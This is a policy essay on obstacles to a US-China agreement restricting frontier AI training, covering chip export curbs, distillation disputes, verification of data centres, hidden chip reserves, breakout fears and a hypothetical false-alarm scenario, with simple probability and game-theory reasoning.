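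Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Zhipu (Z.AI) may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027. The rule protects the American lead by slowing Chinese labs, so no explanation could make it look harmless to the Chinese government.

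Scott Bessent leads the AI talks, and his Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, which made the rule harder to separate from the talks. ABC News reports that the rule took effect immediately, while The Business Times gives the date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington was using the talks to keep Beijing calm while it cut off the chips. Domestic politics may explain the timing better, since Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

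Bessent sees no conflict between the new chip limits and the understanding on military AI. In an interview the day after the summit, he praised both and said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

An agreement to restrain AI would not remove this problem, because Washington would want to keep its chip limits in case the agreement failed. Beijing could take that as a sign that Washington expected to leave. The rule's reporting requirement could be more useful than the rest of it, because inspectors would need to know who was using overseas data centres. The two governments could start to build a verification system by applying the requirement to American companies as well and sharing the results.

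### Quarrels that take over the talks

American officials have accused Chinese labs of improper distillation before or during most of the year's diplomacy. They did so in April, before Trump's visit to Beijing, and raised the issue again in July with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Chinese officials there defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

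On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first AI dialogue, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. They alleged that the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, often through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies added that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which extended the complaint from the companies to Beijing.

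China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but if the American account is correct, that doesn't excuse using proxies to evade another company's restrictions.

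The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering and data. Zhipu's experience partly supports both views. The Business Times reports that stronger safeguards against distillation have helped delay the company's next flagship model, but in the meantime Zhipu released a model that it says matches competitors about three times as large.

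If Chinese labs rely on copying American models, as the American view holds, a pause looks safer because they would soon have less to copy. Negotiators could usefully discuss this, but an argument about theft leaves little room for it. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress warned both sides against spending all their time on distillation and export controls. Negotiations over other issues can also interfere. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, noted that a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching just as Beijing considered how to retaliate over chips.

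Another dispute arose the day after the Shenzhen summit, when the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies they examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees compared this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They argued that models would be harder to remove because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into other products.

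Some of the committees' concerns are about safety. They cited an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a model that its American developer had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. They also wrote that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. But the committees treated low prices and Chinese market share as part of the same threat. Beijing had asked Washington to separate security from competition, and the report shows why that is difficult.

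The committees also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. People who fear losing control of AI would welcome such a restriction, since nobody can recall an open model once it is released. But the committees cited it as a sign that a cheap product might become costly once American companies depended on it. If Beijing did hold back a dangerous model, many in Congress might see the decision as a commercial trap. An American president who wanted to admit Chinese inspectors to American labs would need support from some of the same lawmakers.

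### Sites that inspectors cannot enter

Beijing would probably be as unwilling as the Pentagon to let foreign inspectors into its most secret data centres. The House committees' annexes include one on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a classified one that Chinese officials can't read or answer. By contrast, The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection with the military. Without access to military sites, outsiders would have trouble establishing whether such connections exist.

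Even a modest exemption could undo an agreement, but the size of the exemption matters much more than whether one exists. MIRI researchers estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips could complete about 300 runs a year at their proposed training cap, while a site with 100 chips could complete only about three.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access, under which a host can cover sensitive equipment and shut down its computers while inspectors look around. For AI, inspectors might stay outside and measure the electricity going in. This would let them estimate the most computing the site could do, but not what the computing was for. Each government would have to accept that the other had some secret AI, up to that limit.

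### Fear of breakout

The fear of breakout is that a rival will leave an agreement, or cheat on it, and gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond. The Cairo Review essay warned that either country might consider a cyber or physical attack on its rival's data centres if it thought the rival was close to such a lead. It also suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips.

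A frightened government could also prepare a hidden reserve of chips, researchers and copies of its best model, to use only if the other side broke the agreement first. The reserve would look much like preparation for cheating if the other side found it. There is no public evidence that either country has built one for this purpose.

Suppose each government hides 10,000 chips to cover what its spies may have missed, plus one chip for every two that it thinks the other has hidden. If both guess correctly, the reserves settle at 20,000 chips each. If they instead add nine chips for every ten, the reserves settle at 100,000 each. If they add one chip for every chip the other hides, neither ever feels that it has enough. Better intelligence would reduce the initial 10,000 and therefore the later totals.

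Finding hidden chips should damage trust less if an honest government might also have had a reason to hide them. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere, and then finds a secret reserve. If nine in ten insincere governments and half of sincere ones would keep such a reserve, Washington's estimate should fall only to about 56 per cent. If just one in ten sincere governments would, it should fall to about 21 per cent. An agreement that let both sides keep equal, declared reserves would remove the main innocent reason for hiding one, so a secret reserve would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

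Chinese companies have a reason to hide some of their chips, because smugglers brought them into the country. A complete list could expose the suppliers, and the owners could lose their chips. Beijing might therefore submit an incomplete list even if it intended to obey every limit on training. An amnesty for chips declared by a set date would help, though Washington would have to forgive violations of its own export laws.

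### Countries outside the deal

Labs could also evade a two-party deal through the five countries that the November rule singled out. If inspectors could visit data centres only in the United States and China, a lab from either country could rent chips in Malaysia or Brazil. After the rule appeared, Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. Under a pause, the owners of idle chips would have the same reason to look for new customers, including labs in countries that had not signed the agreement. To prevent this, the host governments would have to admit inspectors, and they would want something in return.

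Other countries could also help by testing models for both sides, but rivalry may already be making that harder. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. Some British officials feared that American companies were following their government's protectionism. If even a close ally loses access, Beijing will find it harder to believe a neutral tester could get it.

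Even if the United States and China stopped all new training at home, developers elsewhere could still improve an open-weight model that a Chinese lab had already published. Their versions would probably fall short of the frontier at first, but would improve each year as training methods did.

Open models also make it harder to know whom to blame for an attack. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, relying on public reports, wrote that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek. The tool was open source, so its origin is very weak evidence of who used it. An American official who already suspected Beijing might still treat the use of a Chinese model as evidence of Beijing's involvement.

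A mistake of this kind would be most dangerous if it involved the military. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). American and Chinese security experts have proposed red lines around nuclear systems for this reason. Both governments should have days or weeks to investigate a suspected breach of a training limit, if the agreement allows them that time.

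### How a power surge could end an agreement

Suppose that in 2029 the United States and China have capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and opened their declared data centres to each other's inspectors, and that both are complying. American satellites then show a data centre in Guizhou, China, giving off unusual heat. Analysts think it is drawing an extra 40 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 H100s. If those chips were training a model, they could reach the cap in seven hours.

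In fact, the cooling has failed at another of the company's sites, and engineers have moved customers' work to Guizhou. They have told nobody abroad, because the agreement requires them to report only training.

How alarming the surge looks to analysts depends on how likely they already thought cheating was. Suppose a secret training run would cause such a surge 80 per cent of the time, and that without one, innocent causes would produce a similar surge 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who had put the chance of cheating at 2 per cent should raise it to about 25 per cent. A colleague who had put it at 20 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent, so the president would hear two very different estimates based on the same evidence.

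On Saturday, the US government asks for an explanation through the incident channel. The Chinese officials who receive the question don't know the answer and would rather say nothing than risk being wrong. By Wednesday a newspaper has the story, and members of Congress are demanding a response.

Better information could resolve the suspicion. If the agreement had required companies to report large movements of work between sites, Washington would have known the cause of the heat before detecting it. The company could also show inspectors its records. Suppose an honest company could produce records that matched its machines' activity nine times in ten, and a cheating company only once in ten. Matching records would then reduce the first analyst's estimate of the chance of cheating to about 4 per cent and the second's to about 31 per cent.

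No records arrive. On Thursday the president allows American labs to prepare to resume training, but not to start it. The labs recall staff and load data onto their machines. Chinese intelligence notices, and Beijing concludes that Washington invented the accusation as an excuse to leave the agreement.

A grace period could prevent this step. Both governments could agree in advance that, for ten days after a complaint, neither would resume banned training or prepare to. During those days, the operator would have to switch off the disputed chips or let inspectors watch them. Otherwise, an operator that was cheating could use the ten days to complete about 34 training runs at the cap.

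The following Monday, Beijing turns away American inspectors because it expects them to collect secrets on their way out. Washington feels it has to respond, and the agreement lets it do so only by withdrawing. If the agreement allowed a graded response, Washington could instead let American labs do as much extra training as the disputed chips might have done, under Chinese inspection, until inspectors cleared the Guizhou site. A government that cheated would gain little or no lead, and an honest one would have a way back into full compliance.

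Instead the president withdraws, and labs in both countries start new training runs within days. The company's repair records reach Washington two weeks later. By then each government has good evidence that the other is racing.

American and Soviet officials handled a similar puzzle much better in 1973. American analysts had seen a new kind of silo being built at Soviet missile bases, although an agreement signed the year before had frozen the number of missile launchers. The Americans raised this in a joint commission set up for such questions. Soviet officials replied that the silos would hold launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually concluded that this was true. Because the commission's meetings were confidential, neither government had to defend itself in public before it knew the facts.

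### Cheating and honest mistakes

A government that trains a model in secret, builds up a reserve of chips for a sudden break from the agreement or deliberately stalls talks is acting in bad faith. But sincere governments can also misread chip controls, let a trade dispute take over their meetings or hide chips out of fear. These problems need different remedies from those for bad faith.

| Problem | Remedy if both sides are sincere | Remedy if one side is cheating |
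|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Give notice and say what would end them | Keep or tighten them |
| Talks stuck on trade disputes | Move the disputes to separate negotiators | Set deadlines and stop making concessions |
| Undeclared chips | Offer an amnesty and allow equal, open reserves | Search for them and stop selling new ones |
| A closed military site | Use managed access and limit its power supply | Treat continued refusal as a breach |
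| Training in a third country | Bring the host into the inspection system | Cut off the data centre and penalise the lab |
| An unexplained surge | Allow time to explain it | Stop the disputed chips at once |

A government usually has to act before it knows whether its rival is cheating. Treating an honest rival as a cheat can create the race the government fears, but waiting for a cheat to explain itself may lose the government its lead. The best measures work reasonably well whether or not the rival is cheating. Switching off disputed chips for ten days, for example, would delay an honest company's customers but stop a cheat's training run. Amnesties work less well against a cheat, which could declare most of its chips and hide the rest, so searches would need to continue alongside them.

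### Whether rivalry can hold a deal together

Rivalry also gives each side a reason to watch the other and the means to punish it. Beijing can restrict exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, and Washington can restrict chips, so both have something to lose from breaking a bargain. The threat of retaliation may already have restrained Washington a little. According to ABC News, Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

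A government has more reason to keep an agreement when it faces the choice repeatedly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race, while a side that cheats a rival that keeps it gets 4. Suppose the two governments renew the agreement every six months, learn after each period what the other did, and race from then on if either cheated. Let *w* be the chance that the relationship continues for another period. Always keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *w*), and cheating is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good if *w* is one third or more, even if neither government cares about honesty. If cheating gets 20 instead of 4, *w* has to be at least 17/19, or about 89 per cent.

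The argument works best when a cheat gains slowly and its victim can still respond. If a secret project could gain a permanent lead within one period, the cheat would not have to fear punishment in the next. Punishment also has to allow for mistakes. If two governments responded to any apparent breach by racing forever, one false alarm would destroy the agreement. If each instead copied the other's last move, a single mistake could set off a long exchange of retaliation.

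Close watching doesn't guarantee a quick response. American agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, but they didn't publicly name the six companies until September 2026. They may well have known much earlier and kept quiet to protect their sources. A government that caught a secret training run would also have to choose between protecting its sources and responding quickly, and the cheat could keep training while it stayed quiet.
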